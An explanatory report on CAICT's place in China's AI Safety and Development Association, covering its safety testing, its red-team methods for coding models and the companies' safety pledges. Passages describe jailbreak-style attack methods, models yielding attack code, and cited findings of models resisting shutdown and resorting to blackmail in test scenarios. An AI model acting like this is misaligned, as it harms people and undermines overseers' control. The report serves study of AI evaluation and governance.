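# CAICT's role in the China AI Safety and Development Association

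## What are CAICT and the China AI Safety and Development Association?

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of eight Chinese universities and research institutes that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. It debuted in Paris in February 2025, alongside an international AI summit. One member is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute that answers to China's industry ministry, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). CAICT was already testing AI models and gathering safety pledges from companies before the association existed, so the two bodies' work is easy to confuse.

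*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) defines AI safety institutes (AISIs) as government-backed organisations with a responsibility for reducing AI risks, sometimes catastrophic risks in particular. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. The British institute planned to test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice launch a cyberattack. The EU's AI Office, as ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* points out, has regulatory powers and does almost no research, yet in practice it has filled the role of an AISI by acting as a representative. A body can therefore count as an AISI without testing anything, which is relevant to the Chinese association. Several institutes have since changed their names, including the British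 one, now the AI Security Institute, and the American one, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### China's absence from the 2024 network

In November 2024 the US Commerce Department convened the first meeting of an International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The ten initial members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration a year earlier and sent representatives to the next summit, in South Korea in May 2024, but it was not among the countries that committed there to building such a network. A few Chinese experts joined some of the San Francisco meetings as individuals.

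The simplest reason is that China had no institute to send. Several government-linked bodies did similar work, but none was the official counterpart. Singer and colleagues describe the second half of 2024 as a period of rival bids, when new institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai and websites appeared that purported to represent a Chinese AISI.

Nobody has explained publicly why the government did not settle the matter sooner. *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025), published by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, collects observers' private guesses. Perhaps the bureaucracy was slow, or the organisers wanted only "like-minded" partners, or Chinese officials feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then receiving no invitation. According to Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit*, the Chinese delegation in Paris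 leaned towards the view that China had been deliberately excluded. It saw the network as an effort to standardise model testing within the West and so create rules that left China out.

### CAICT and the industry alliance

CAICT does research, drafts technical standards and tests AI products. Its research includes a framework for AI security from 2018, well before AI safety was an established field, and a broad survey of the industry, 中国信通院's *人工智能产业发展研究报告* (2026). In March 2026, China published its first industry standard for embodied AI (AI that acts through robots and other machines), which CAICT had drafted with more than 40 other organisations, according to 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly bulletin from a state engineering centre for industrial cybersecurity. A month later, the bulletin reported, CAICT began its first tests of "skills", the modules that connect AI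 agents to outside tools and data, using 15 indicators and more than 70 detailed items. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) that predates the association, recommended CAICT to foreign institutes as a partner on evaluations.

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) is a consortium of companies and other organisations under MIIT's guidance, and CAICT runs its secretariat. In December 2024 the alliance published voluntary AI Safety Commitments (the 2024 Commitments) with 17 company signatories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Since April 2024, CAICT and AIIA have also run the AI Safety Benchmark, a series of model safety tests.

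### The association's members, task and names

The eight members are:

- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID)
- CAICT

CAICT and CCID are under MIIT. CCID has little specific connection to AI, and Singer and colleagues call it the most surprising participant. The Beijing Institute for AI Safety and Governance, one of the bodies founded during the manoeuvring of 2024, is not a member, and neither is a similarly named group in Shanghai.

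The association's contact address and telephone number are both at Tsinghua University. Soon after the launch, Geopolitechs described the association as a loose network with no secretariat or executive body. The association's stated task is to represent China in dialogue and cooperation with AI safety research institutions abroad. In July 2026, it held a closed-door workshop at the World AI Conference (WAIC), the annual AI fair in Shanghai. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), an account of the workshop by Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, lists the same eight members and repeats the claim to represent China. It also says that the association will "continue to advance research" on evaluating the most advanced models and will promote safety standards, both fields in which CAICT has long been active.

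The association's Chinese name is 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, literally the "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who introduced the body to foreign audiences, called it the "AI Safety and Development Network" in an op-ed, *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (Fu, 2025). An older website, which the Internet Archive first captured in September 2024, uses the same Chinese name but a third English name. DigiChina found no person or organisation associated with the site.

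Singer and colleagues suspect that the order was reversed deliberately, to put safety first for foreigners and development first at home. They also suggest that "association" may help avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Both are guesses, though the first fits Chinese AI policy's standing formula of equal emphasis on development and safety.

The word 安全 (ānquán) is also ambiguous, because it means both "safety" and "security". At the international summits, it refers to AI safety. In Chinese compounds such as 国家安全 (national security) and 网络安全 (cybersecurity), it means security, and CAICT's 2018 framework belongs to that older line of thinking. A Chinese document with "safety" in its English title may therefore be about loss of control over AI, stolen data or forbidden content.

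### The Paris launch

The association introduced itself on 11 February 2025 at an official side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance organised the event, and more than 60 experts took part. Xue Lan, the Tsinghua institute's dean and an adviser to China's State Council, chaired it. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and Turing Award winner, gave the keynote. The foreign speakers included Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who called for safety reviews of powerful systems before deployment.

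CAICT's speaker was Wei Liang, a CAICT vice president and a vice chair of a standards study group at the International Telecommunication Union. He began with government plans and standards: the 2017 national AI development plan, a 2024 guide to standards for the AI industry, and a draft "AI Security Standard System 1.0". He then turned to industry's work, naming the 2024 Commitments, a report on AI risk governance, and the AI Safety Benchmark. The English summary by the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), translates 安全 as "security" in the commitments' title and as "safety" in the benchmark's name, in the same sentence. The Chinese report, 光明网's *“人工智能技术及其应用进展”专题边会在巴黎举行* (2026), uses 安全 for both.

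In both accounts, Wei credits this work to Chinese industry without presenting it as the association's. It could hardly have been the association's work, since the association made its first appearance that day. CAICT came to Paris with a record that it and AIIA had already built.

The association also circulated an Initiative on Promoting International Cooperation on AI Safety and Inclusive Development, which Singer and colleagues reprint in both languages. Its six points are:

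1. Build a global framework for AI safety with the United Nations as the central forum, in which AI safety institutes discuss common risks and share good practice. The world should know about the most advanced systems and be able to stop dangerous models from spreading.
2. Cooperate against misuse, including disinformation and the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised crime.
3. Seek scientific consensus on severe risks and red lines, set early warning thresholds for systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", and invest more in safety research.
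4. Share information on standards, regulation and research among scientific institutions, companies and governments.
5. Work together on technical safeguards, through international research networks and expert panels that identify and assess risks.
6. Help countries with less developed AI to govern it, with infrastructure, training, and platforms for safety testing.

The English version of the third point mentions setting thresholds, while the Chinese mentions only early warning (预警) of such systems, which is a slightly looser promise. The initiative mentions testing and standards, CAICT's main areas of work, several times, but its six points are appeals to governments and institutions in general and include no task for CAICT or any other member.

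### CAICT's people in the association

Three CAICT officials have a visible link to the association, including Wei Liang, who spoke for CAICT in Paris, and Wei Kai. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) lists Wei Kai as one of the leading figures on the association's website. In September 2026, the business outlet Yicai (第一财经) gave his title as director of CAICT's Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in *信通院人工智能所所长一行到亚信安全参观交流* (2026). The website was still online on 1 April 2026, when the California-based Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) accessed it for *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), but the list of names may have changed since the 2025 article. Being listed also reveals little about a person's duties. When DigiChina looked in February 2025, the site named ten "experts" without giving their roles, and the association had announced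 no director.

The most senior of the three is Yu Xiaohui, who heads CAICT and is also AIIA's secretary-general. He still led CAICT in March 2026, when gmt8press' *Yu Xiaohui, Dean of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology* (2026) reported his speech at the Boao Forum, a yearly conference in southern China. At the association's WAIC session in July 2025, Yu led the release of a revised set of company pledges, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework (the 2025 Framework), with representatives of Tsinghua, the Shanghai laboratory and CCID. CAICT's statement on the release, published with the text of CnAISDA's *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025), describes CAICT as both a member of the research network and the secretariat of AIIA. Yu therefore attended as head of CAICT and secretary-general of AIIA, neither of which is an office in the association.

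CAICT is less visible at the July 2026 workshop. Tsinghua's account names speakers from Tsinghua and the Shanghai laboratory, and mentions CAICT only as one of the founding institutions. More than 70 people attended, so CAICT staff may well have been among them.

### Government backing

Fu Ying made the first public claim of state support on 10 February 2025, the day before the launch. Asked at a Tony Blair Institute forum in Paris why China had no AI safety institute, Fu said that China had set up a network "with government support" that was equivalent to other countries' institutes (CISS, *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance at the Paris AI Summit*, 2025). Fu said China had chosen a network so that the many government departments, institutions and companies already working on AI safety could all take part. Fu was well placed to know, but had left government and was working at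 Tsinghua, the university at the centre of the association. Tsinghua's report of the launch also mentions the Chinese government's support.

On 26 July 2025, at the association's WAIC session, Huo Fupeng said that several institutions had established the association "with the support of the government". Huo directs the Center for Innovation-Driven Development at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency. *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter by the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, calls his statement the first public confirmation by an official.

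Neither Fu nor Huo said which part of the government they meant. A month before Huo's speech, Singer and colleagues had suggested that the NDRC might be the department behind the association. The choice of Huo as a speaker is consistent with that but doesn't prove it. MIIT is another candidate, since two of the eight members belong to it and the director of one of its key laboratories also spoke in Paris. The Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Science and Technology have also shaped Chinese AI rules. The trade news service MLex called the association only "semi-governmental" in *Chinese association unveils AI safety, development initiative at Paris Summit* (MLex). CAICT itself answers to MIIT, but that does not make MIIT the association's sponsor.

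## What can CAICT test, and does the association use it?

CAICT tests how often AI models produce harmful content, invent facts, flatter their users or help to write malicious code. It also certifies AI products that pass its safety evaluations. This work appears under the names of CAICT and AIIA, and there is little public sign that the association uses it.

### How a company gets a certificate

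The process starts with a public call. In early 2026 CAICT invited Chinese companies to register for its first batch of AI safety evaluations of the year. It planned to run the tests in June and July, then issue certificates and publicise the results. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of a newsletter by the political scientist Jeff Ding, gives an example from each of the five categories:

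- **Internal safety:** the safety of coding models
- **Platform safety:** the trustworthiness of platforms for developing large models
- **Application safety:** the safety of AI smartphones
- **AI-empowered security:** automation tests for AI agents
- **Infrastructure safety:** the "AI coding autonomy rate"

Most of these examples concern products and tools built around a model. The last one, judging by its name, measures how much code AI can write without human help, which is not really a safety test in the usual sense.

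Most of the public information about the 2026 certificates comes from companies that passed. On 8 July, at a conference CAICT co-hosted in Beijing, the AI company Unisound (云知声) announced that its agent 兽牙Claw had passed CAICT's first safety evaluation of business agents that carry out tasks across a company's software. The announcement, in 千龙网's *中国信通院首批智能体评估成果发布* (2026), fits the dates of the June and July tests, but it is unclear whether the evaluation was part of that round.

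A second announcement followed in November, in 中华网's *数美科技通过中国信通院多模态大模型安全审核能力评测* (2026). The company Shumei (数美科技) had passed an evaluation in the second 2026 batch of a CAICT series called 智守安全. The first batch may have been the June and July round, though that too is unconfirmed. Shumei's product is a filter that sits around other companies' models, and CAICT checked six abilities:

1. spotting harmful text, images, audio and video, including harmless-looking pieces that become harmful in combination
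2. giving safe answers to sensitive questions
3. blocking attacks on the model
4. labelling AI-generated content and tracing problems
5. passing difficult cases to human reviewers
6. letting a company adjust its safety rules

Shumei received a certificate at the "excellent" level and told customers that its product had reached a "national-level" standard, which is the company's own description. Companies that fail have no reason to issue a press release, so such announcements don't show how hard the evaluations are to pass.

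### From Fangsheng to the AI Safety Benchmark

CAICT's earlier evaluations ran on a platform called Fangsheng. According to IAPS, the platform checked models' output for gender bias, violence and offences against "public order and morality". In a report about Fangsheng, CAICT prominently cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's fear that AI could take over from humanity. One of the platform's benchmarks apparently tested whether a model would make "appeals for rights".

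The AI Safety Benchmark followed in April 2024. Its first round covered similar topics, including two that ChinAI's *Abandoned?* translates as "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity". CAICT describes the benchmark in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance released that January. More than 30 organisations joined CAICT and AIIA in launching the benchmark. It has over a million test items and uses more than 20 methods of attack, including prompt injection, which inserts hostile instructions into the text that a model reads. The items cover basic red lines, data security and social ethics.

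In 2025 CAICT reorganised the benchmark into version 2.0, which has five dimensions: content, protection, application, scenario and frontier. These differ from the five categories of the 2026 certificates. ChinAI treats the certificates as part of the benchmark, so the two programmes are not clearly separate.

A certificate names the product that passed, but the quarterly benchmark results generally describe a group of models without attributing scores to companies. In the last quarter of 2024, for example, CAICT tested nine multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) and seven language models against various attacks. One of the multimodal models was DeepSeek-VL-Chat, but CAICT did not make its score public.

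The next round, published in May 2025, covered only hallucination, the tendency of models to state falsehoods as facts. Ding concluded at the time that the benchmark was shrinking, but withdrew this in 2026 because he had overlooked CAICT's tests of coding models. Of the three Chinese safety benchmarks he reviewed, only CAICT's was updated regularly. Flames, a benchmark from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University, had not been updated since December 2023.

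Hallucination remained a main subject. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* describes a CAICT test in which all 15 models hallucinated more than 10% of the time. CAICT puts the rate for multimodal models above 30%.

The most recent results, from November 2026, concern sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users at the expense of the truth. CAICT tested whether 26 models would stick to facts, independent judgement and principles under pressure. On average, the models gave in 9.4% of the time, and the worst did so 25.5% of the time, according to TMTPost's *AI Safety Benchmark大模型迎合谄媚风险测试2026 Q3版结果发布* (2026). The average is misleading because fourteen models exceeded 10% and eleven stayed below 5%, with only one in between. TMTPost's summary doesn't name the models, so someone choosing a model can't tell from it which group that model belongs to.

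CAICT sometimes names the model it tested. In a joint test with the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, it found that 6% of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 model touched on sensitive categories. CAICT called this a "new type of content security risk" because the problem lay in the reasoning that precedes an answer. Elsewhere it reported that harmful output from an unnamed Chinese reasoning model rose by 200% when testers tried to lure it into misbehaving. Without the starting rate, this tripling could mean a rise from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%.

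Some of CAICT's headline figures are even vaguer. *Asia turns a new leaf in its AI ascent* (Li, 2026) reported CAICT's statement that the world's mainstream language models still have "15 to 30 percent of safety-related issues" to address, but it is not clear what the percentage refers to.

### The 2025 test of coding models

CAICT's most detailed published test of dangerous assistance covered 15 open-source coding models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen series, four from Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) and two from DeepSeek. CAICT tested whether the models would malfunction, for instance by writing faulty code, and whether they would help someone who wanted to do harm, for instance by writing malware.

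The January 2026 report describes how CAICT builds such tests. Its staff take pieces of code from real open-source projects, turn them into risky tasks, and use attack techniques to make the requests harder to refuse. The set has more than 15,000 items in nine programming languages, with 14 types of basic function and 13 methods of attack. CAICT probably used this set, or an earlier version of it, to get the 2025 results.

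Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports the main findings for the three types of task:

| Task | What the model has to do | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-code | Write code from a description | Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts; 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes |
| Code-to-code | Rewrite or extend existing code | Models resisted malicious rewriting 53.7% of the time |
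| Code-to-text | Explain or describe code | Models made errors, but CAICT judged the potential for misuse lower |

When testers used more advanced prompt attacks, the models rejected fewer than 40% of the requests. CAICT rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium and two as high. It rated coding models as a whole as medium risk and warned that they could enable large, autonomous cyberattacks.

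CAICT named the three developers but anonymised most of the results. Even so, at least five of Alibaba's nine models must have received a medium or high rating, because eleven of the 15 models did and only six of the 15 came from Zhipu and DeepSeek.

CAICT also works with Alibaba. Researchers at the two organizations and Nanjing University wrote *Chinese SafetyQA* (Tan, Zheng et al., 2025), which presents a benchmark of models' factual knowledge about safety. Alibaba has also signed AIIA's 2024 Commitments. A tester with such close ties to the companies it tests might be lenient with them. The coding results show no sign of that, although keeping them anonymous spares the companies most of the embarrassment.

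CAICT most likely released some of the results in July 2025 and the full set four months later. Concordia AI says that CAICT published the results on 24 November 2025, together with a 58-page report on AI safety, and calls this their "first full publication". ChinAI dates the release to July, a date it took from that report.

The rates are good evidence that the models' safeguards were weak. A person without expertise could get working attack code from them about one time in three, and a malicious request to rewrite code succeeded nearly half the time. Repeating the test on later models would also show whether safeguards were improving.

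Estimating real-world danger from these numbers is much harder. The 32.7% is a share of CAICT's own test requests, which it designed to elicit bad behaviour, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary users receive attack code. "Working" code can mean anything from a simple script that is easy to find online to a new and damaging tool. To measure how much the models help an attacker, CAICT would need a comparison group of people attempting the same tasks with only a search engine. The published figures include no such comparison.

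If the 32.7% and the 9.5% are both shares of all attempts, then about seven in ten pieces of working attack code still needed changes before they could do real harm. A novice might not manage those changes. But the models are open, so a skilled attacker can download them and train the safeguards away. The risk from such an attacker depends on how capable the model is, and hardly at all on how often it refuses.

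The Shanghai AI Laboratory, another member of the association, has studied something closer to that second question. With two academic partners, it built PACEbench, which tests whether models can break into simulated networks with several machines and real defences. Concordia AI reports that the seven advanced models in the study completed some simple tasks, did much worse on complex networks, and never got past defences such as web application firewalls. So a model could do badly on CAICT's test, by agreeing to write attack code, and still fail to carry out an attack. Both tests used models available in 2025, so neither shows what current models can do.

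### Why loss of control ranks medium-low

The November 2025 report also proposes a way to decide which AI risks deserve attention first. It scores each risk on the severity of the harm, the likelihood that it will occur, and the maturity of the technology involved. Concordia AI's summary gives four levels:

- **High priority:** severe and likely risks that already appear in current systems. CAICT gives no specific examples.
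- **Medium priority:** data leaks from chatbots in certain industries, which are likely and involve mature technology but do relatively little harm.
- **Medium-low priority:** self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks). The harm would be very severe, but CAICT considers it unlikely in the near term and the technology immature.
- **Low priority:** risks from applications that are still at the proof-of-concept stage, or whose threat is limited in scope.

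The scoring method thus ranks loss of control below a customer-service chatbot that leaks data. Likelihood and maturity overlap, because a risk that depends on future technology is almost by definition unlikely today. If severity, likelihood and maturity carry similar weight, such a risk loses points twice for much the same reason, and even the highest severity score can only partly offset the loss. Multiplying severity by probability could produce a very different order, since a small chance of an enormous harm can outweigh a near-certain small one.

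The ranking makes more sense as a guide to what companies should fix now, and CAICT adds that loss of control calls for long-term monitoring and technical preparation. Its January 2026 report gives loss of control considerable attention, citing results from two American organisations. In an experiment by the research group Palisade, OpenAI's o3 model refused to shut down in 7 of 100 trials, and Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs of a test scenario. CAICT's own published figures, however, are mostly about content, hallucination, sycophancy and code.

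In its November report, CAICT acknowledges that foreign evaluations focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones look more at whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values.

### The missing weapons risk

According to Concordia AI, the November report does not discuss the use of AI to help make or deploy chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Concordia AI calls the omission surprising because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly warned that advanced AI could be misused in these fields four months earlier, at the association's WAIC session in July 2025.

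There is no public explanation for the omission. It may reflect a difference in audience, since Yu was speaking to an international audience at an AI safety event, where CBRN risks are a standard topic, while CAICT writes its reports largely for Chinese industry. Another possible reason is that these risks are hard to place in a ranking that depends on likelihood. The January report says that companies using AI find it hard to calculate the probability of events such as the use of AI in biological or chemical weapons.

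The January report also mentions that OpenAI tracks CBRN risks, so CAICT is aware of the practice, but the report doesn't describe any CBRN test by CAICT itself.

Within the association, the Shanghai AI Laboratory has gone further than CAICT. In July 2025 it released a framework for managing frontier risks, written with Concordia AI, and a technical report that evaluated 18 models against it. The framework covers biological and chemical risks, cyberattacks, deception and self-replication. A foreign institute that wanted to compare results on biological misuse would therefore have more to discuss with the Shanghai laboratory than with CAICT.

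### Is there a working link to the association?

CAICT's tests would give the association results to exchange with foreign institutes. A global action plan released at WAIC in 2025 called for shared platforms and mutually recognised safety tests. The association is an obvious place to negotiate both, and CAICT is one of its most experienced testers.

Wei Liang's talk in Paris and Yu's warning at WAIC show that CAICT brings its experience to the association's events, but not that the association works with CAICT on testing. Evidence of that would include a test the association commissioned, a report in its name, or an agreement among members to share data and methods.

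None of the results described above carries the association's name. CAICT's January 2026 report credits the benchmark to CAICT and AIIA and does not describe a joint programme. It mentions the association in the chapter on international cooperation, as the host of an event at WAIC, alongside the Paris summit and a technology conference in Singapore. The members also seem to develop their tests separately. CAICT has its benchmark, the Shanghai laboratory has PACEbench and its frontier-risk evaluations, and Tsinghua has its own project.

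The Tsinghua project featured at the association's closed-door workshop on 18 July 2026, during the weeks CAICT had set aside for its own 2026 tests. The workshop covered frontier AI evaluation, safety standards and international cooperation. Andrew Yao opened it with his Tsinghua team's progress on safety benchmarks and automated evaluation. He named misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion" as the three main risks, and argued that trust depends on open methods, shared standards and reproducible evaluations.

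According to the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, Xue Lan then spoke about assessing countries' AI capabilities, Xu Wei of Tsinghua about safety benchmarks, and Xu Jia of the Shanghai laboratory about a "maturity model" for grading safety capabilities. Participants then discussed evaluation methods, the mutual recognition of standards, and the role of AI safety research institutions. The participants included members of delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore and several other countries.

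The published account names no speaker from CAICT, though this would have been a natural occasion for CAICT to present its work if it were the association's testing arm. Yao called for reproducible evaluations, but CAICT habitually withholds models' names, and outsiders cannot check a score without knowing which model received it.

The workshop is still weak evidence, because it was closed and the account of it leaves out who spoke in the open discussion. Members could also be sharing test data privately, and a loose network would have little reason to announce that.

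## How did an industry alliance's safety pledges become the association's?

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed AIIA's 2024 Commitments. In July 2025, a revised version came out at the association's conference session, with a new opening that credits the association's members with launching it. CAICT, as AIIA's secretariat, ran the pledges before and after the change. This is the clearest case of CAICT's work becoming the association's, though the association seems to have contributed only its name and platform.

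### What the companies signed in 2024

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) is an English version of the pledges. The six pledges cover safety teams, model testing, data, infrastructure, transparency and research. The signatories include Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, DeepSeek and Zhipu, as well as ByteDance's cloud business Volcano Engine, the state-owned operator China Mobile and an AI subsidiary of China Telecom. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, was not among them.

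The idea probably came from abroad. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, signed by 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign there. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies beforehand. Singer doesn't think those companies necessarily stayed away for lack of interest. He found similar promises in the Seoul and Chinese texts, sometimes in identical words, which suggests that Seoul directly inspired the Chinese version. Both texts include red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and both ask companies to be open about what their models can and cannot do.

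### The missing thresholds

The biggest difference is in what a company does when a model is too dangerous. The Seoul signatories agreed to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to plan what they would do if a model crossed one. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy the model, according to *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the UK government's press release announcing the deal.

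The 2024 Commitments come closest to this with a promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines". The Chinese wording, 符合实际需求的安全风险基线, is even looser and means baselines that suit actual needs. Each company chooses its own baseline and does not have to publish it. Each company also promises to have procedures for dealing with risks, but the listed measures do not include halting a model's development or release.

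Suppose a developer finds that its new model gives real help to someone trying to make a pathogen. If it followed the Seoul text, it would compare the result with its threshold and withhold the model if it could not fix the problem. The 2024 Commitments would allow it to release the model and mention the risk in the documentation. Zhipu signed both texts, so it had already made the stronger promise.

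Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted AI to boost the economy and was wary of repeating its earlier crackdown on technology companies. That is plausible, but AIIA has not explained why it left the red lines out.

The Chinese text covers data and infrastructure security more thoroughly than Seoul's, and it asks companies to take "appropriate safety measures" when they release open-source models. This matters for companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which let anyone download many of their models. Nobody can recall a model once others have copies, so a threshold would have to apply before release. The word "appropriate" leaves each company to decide what to do at that stage.

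In January 2025, Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul text at the Paris summit the following month. A few more organisations from around the world joined, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) dates the latest additions to 7 February 2025. But the next big step in China was a revision of the domestic pledges.

### The July 2025 session

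CAICT started with implementation. In March 2025, a month after the association's debut in Paris, it began collecting examples of how companies were carrying out the 2024 Commitments.

The revised text, the 2025 Framework, came out on 26 July at a three-hour session that the association hosted at WAIC. The session was the first of the conference's main forums or plenaries to focus explicitly on safety, Concordia AI reports, and the association's first major public activity since Paris. Four Turing Award winners attended: Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Patterson and Andrew Yao. Huo Fupeng confirmed the government's backing there, and Yu Xiaohui warned about AI and weapons.

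Yu led the release with representatives of three other members, so half of the association visibly took part. Because Yu held posts at both CAICT and AIIA, the same people could keep managing the text as it moved from the alliance to the association.

The opening paragraph of the pledges shows the change of ownership. In 2024 it read "we solemnly launch the AI Safety Commitments", where "we" meant the companies. In the 2025 version, the members of the association launch them, and a new sentence states that CAICT leads and promotes the initiative. Much of the rest stayed the same, including the promise to treat the pledges as "our code of conduct".

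The association's members are probably sponsors of the pledges, with companies expected to comply and CAICT running the scheme. CAICT's announcement supports this reading, because in it CAICT assigns the follow-up work to itself and the companies that have signed, but none to the other seven members. Read literally, the text would mean that universities and research institutes adopted a code of conduct for companies, as the English version still calls for specialist teams "within the enterprise".

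### The seven commitments

In brief, a company that follows the 2025 Framework will:

1. put someone in charge of safety, set up a specialist team and manage risks throughout development and deployment
2. test its models, including by red-teaming, before it releases or updates them
3. guard training data against tampering, and keep business secrets and users' data private
4. monitor the software and hardware that its AI runs on, simulate attacks and prepare for incidents
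5. tell the public what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it may carry
6. research frontier safety and prevent misuse in "frontier fields"
7. cooperate internationally on safety and help more people benefit from AI

The first five pledges are essentially the same as in 2024. The English version now tends to pair "security" with "safety", while the Chinese still uses one word, 安全, for both.

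### What changed in the sixth commitment

In 2024, companies promised to assess risks in new areas of application, such as agents based on large models and embodied AI. These risks included "potential biases, discrimination, or uncontrollable elements". They also promised to share their research openly and to develop AI that helps with society's problems.

The 2025 version keeps the promises about research and beneficial AI. It adds that companies should prevent safety risks in frontier fields, do more to assess how people could misuse AI there, and prevent misuse in "high-risk scenarios". These additions move the text closer to the international debate about frontier risks, in which misuse is a central concern.

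However, Concordia AI points out that the new version removes both examples, agents and embodied AI, without defining the frontier risks it does cover. It also removes the words about bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements". That last phrase was vague, but it was the closest the pledges came to mentioning loss of control. Although the revision strengthened the language on people misusing AI, it weakened the language on AI systems that people cannot control.

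The meaning of "frontier" is also unclear. In the Seoul text, the word refers to the most capable models. In the 2024 Commitments, it referred to new uses of AI, such as robots, and the 2025 phrase 前沿领域 ("frontier fields") can still mean that. CAICT's announcement describes the addition as guarding against "frontier AI safety risks" (前沿人工智能安全风险), which sounds closer to the Seoul text than the commitment itself does.

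As a result, one company could claim to comply by testing whether its model helps people make chemical weapons, and another by studying fraud with AI-generated video. Yu's warning at the same session named specific kinds of weapons, so the drafters could easily have listed them. Perhaps they wanted wording that every signatory could accept, including companies that don't build advanced models, but there is no public explanation.

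### The new seventh commitment

The seventh commitment is for companies to join global discussions of AI safety and share their experience of identifying, assessing and preventing risks. It also covers public education and skills training to narrow the gap between people with and without access to AI.

The added pledge to join international discussions reflects the association's purpose of representing China abroad more than any other part of the text does. Singer and colleagues note that the association does not impose binding safety requirements on Chinese developers, so such a pledge suits it well. The pledge could also give foreign AI safety institutes a reason to ask a Chinese company about its testing methods.

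A company could arguably meet this commitment just by sending a speaker to a conference, though. Companies do not promise to give foreign testers access to their models, report serious incidents to other countries or publish test results in a form that others can compare.

### How many companies have signed?

Two accounts of the July release seem to conflict. Concordia AI reports that a new website run by CAICT and AIIA listed five additional signatories: the smartphone makers Honor and Vivo, the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms equipment maker ZTE. With the original 17, that makes 22. But Singer, Elmgren and Guest write in AI Frontiers that some key companies, notably DeepSeek, were absent from "the second round of commitments".

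Both can be true, because DeepSeek was one of the original 17 and so counts toward Concordia AI's total of 22 without being one of the five newcomers. It is less clear whether there was a second round of signing. Unlike the 2024 text, the published 2025 Framework does not list companies, and it names the association's members as launching it. CAICT mentioned "signatory companies" in its announcement but didn't say which version they signed.

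It seems that 22 companies had joined the pledges by July 2025, and that DeepSeek had neither withdrawn nor visibly endorsed the new wording. It is possible that no company has separately signed the 2025 text. If so, the original signatories never explicitly agreed to the new promises on misuse and international cooperation.

The figures from 2026 do not settle the matter. In February, China Daily wrote that the International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review led by Bengio, highlighted voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies. The 17 is probably the 2024 number. In March, according to gmt8press, Yu told the Boao Forum that "more than ten" leading companies had made commitments and disclosed information. That would be an odd way to describe 22 companies, so Yu may have been counting only those that had done both, or only the largest.

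The five newcomers also did little to fill the gaps in the original list. None is known mainly for developing advanced general-purpose models, and Moonshot was still missing.

### Has CAICT checked whether companies comply?

CAICT promised to put the 2025 Framework into practice through disclosure and through "testing and verification" (测试验证). It has started on disclosure, but there is little public sign of verification.

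The new website summarises 43 practices that companies use to carry out the pledges. Concordia AI found the summaries relatively generic, with little detail about what individual companies do. They are also organised around the six commitments of 2024, so they don't show what companies have done about the new seventh one.

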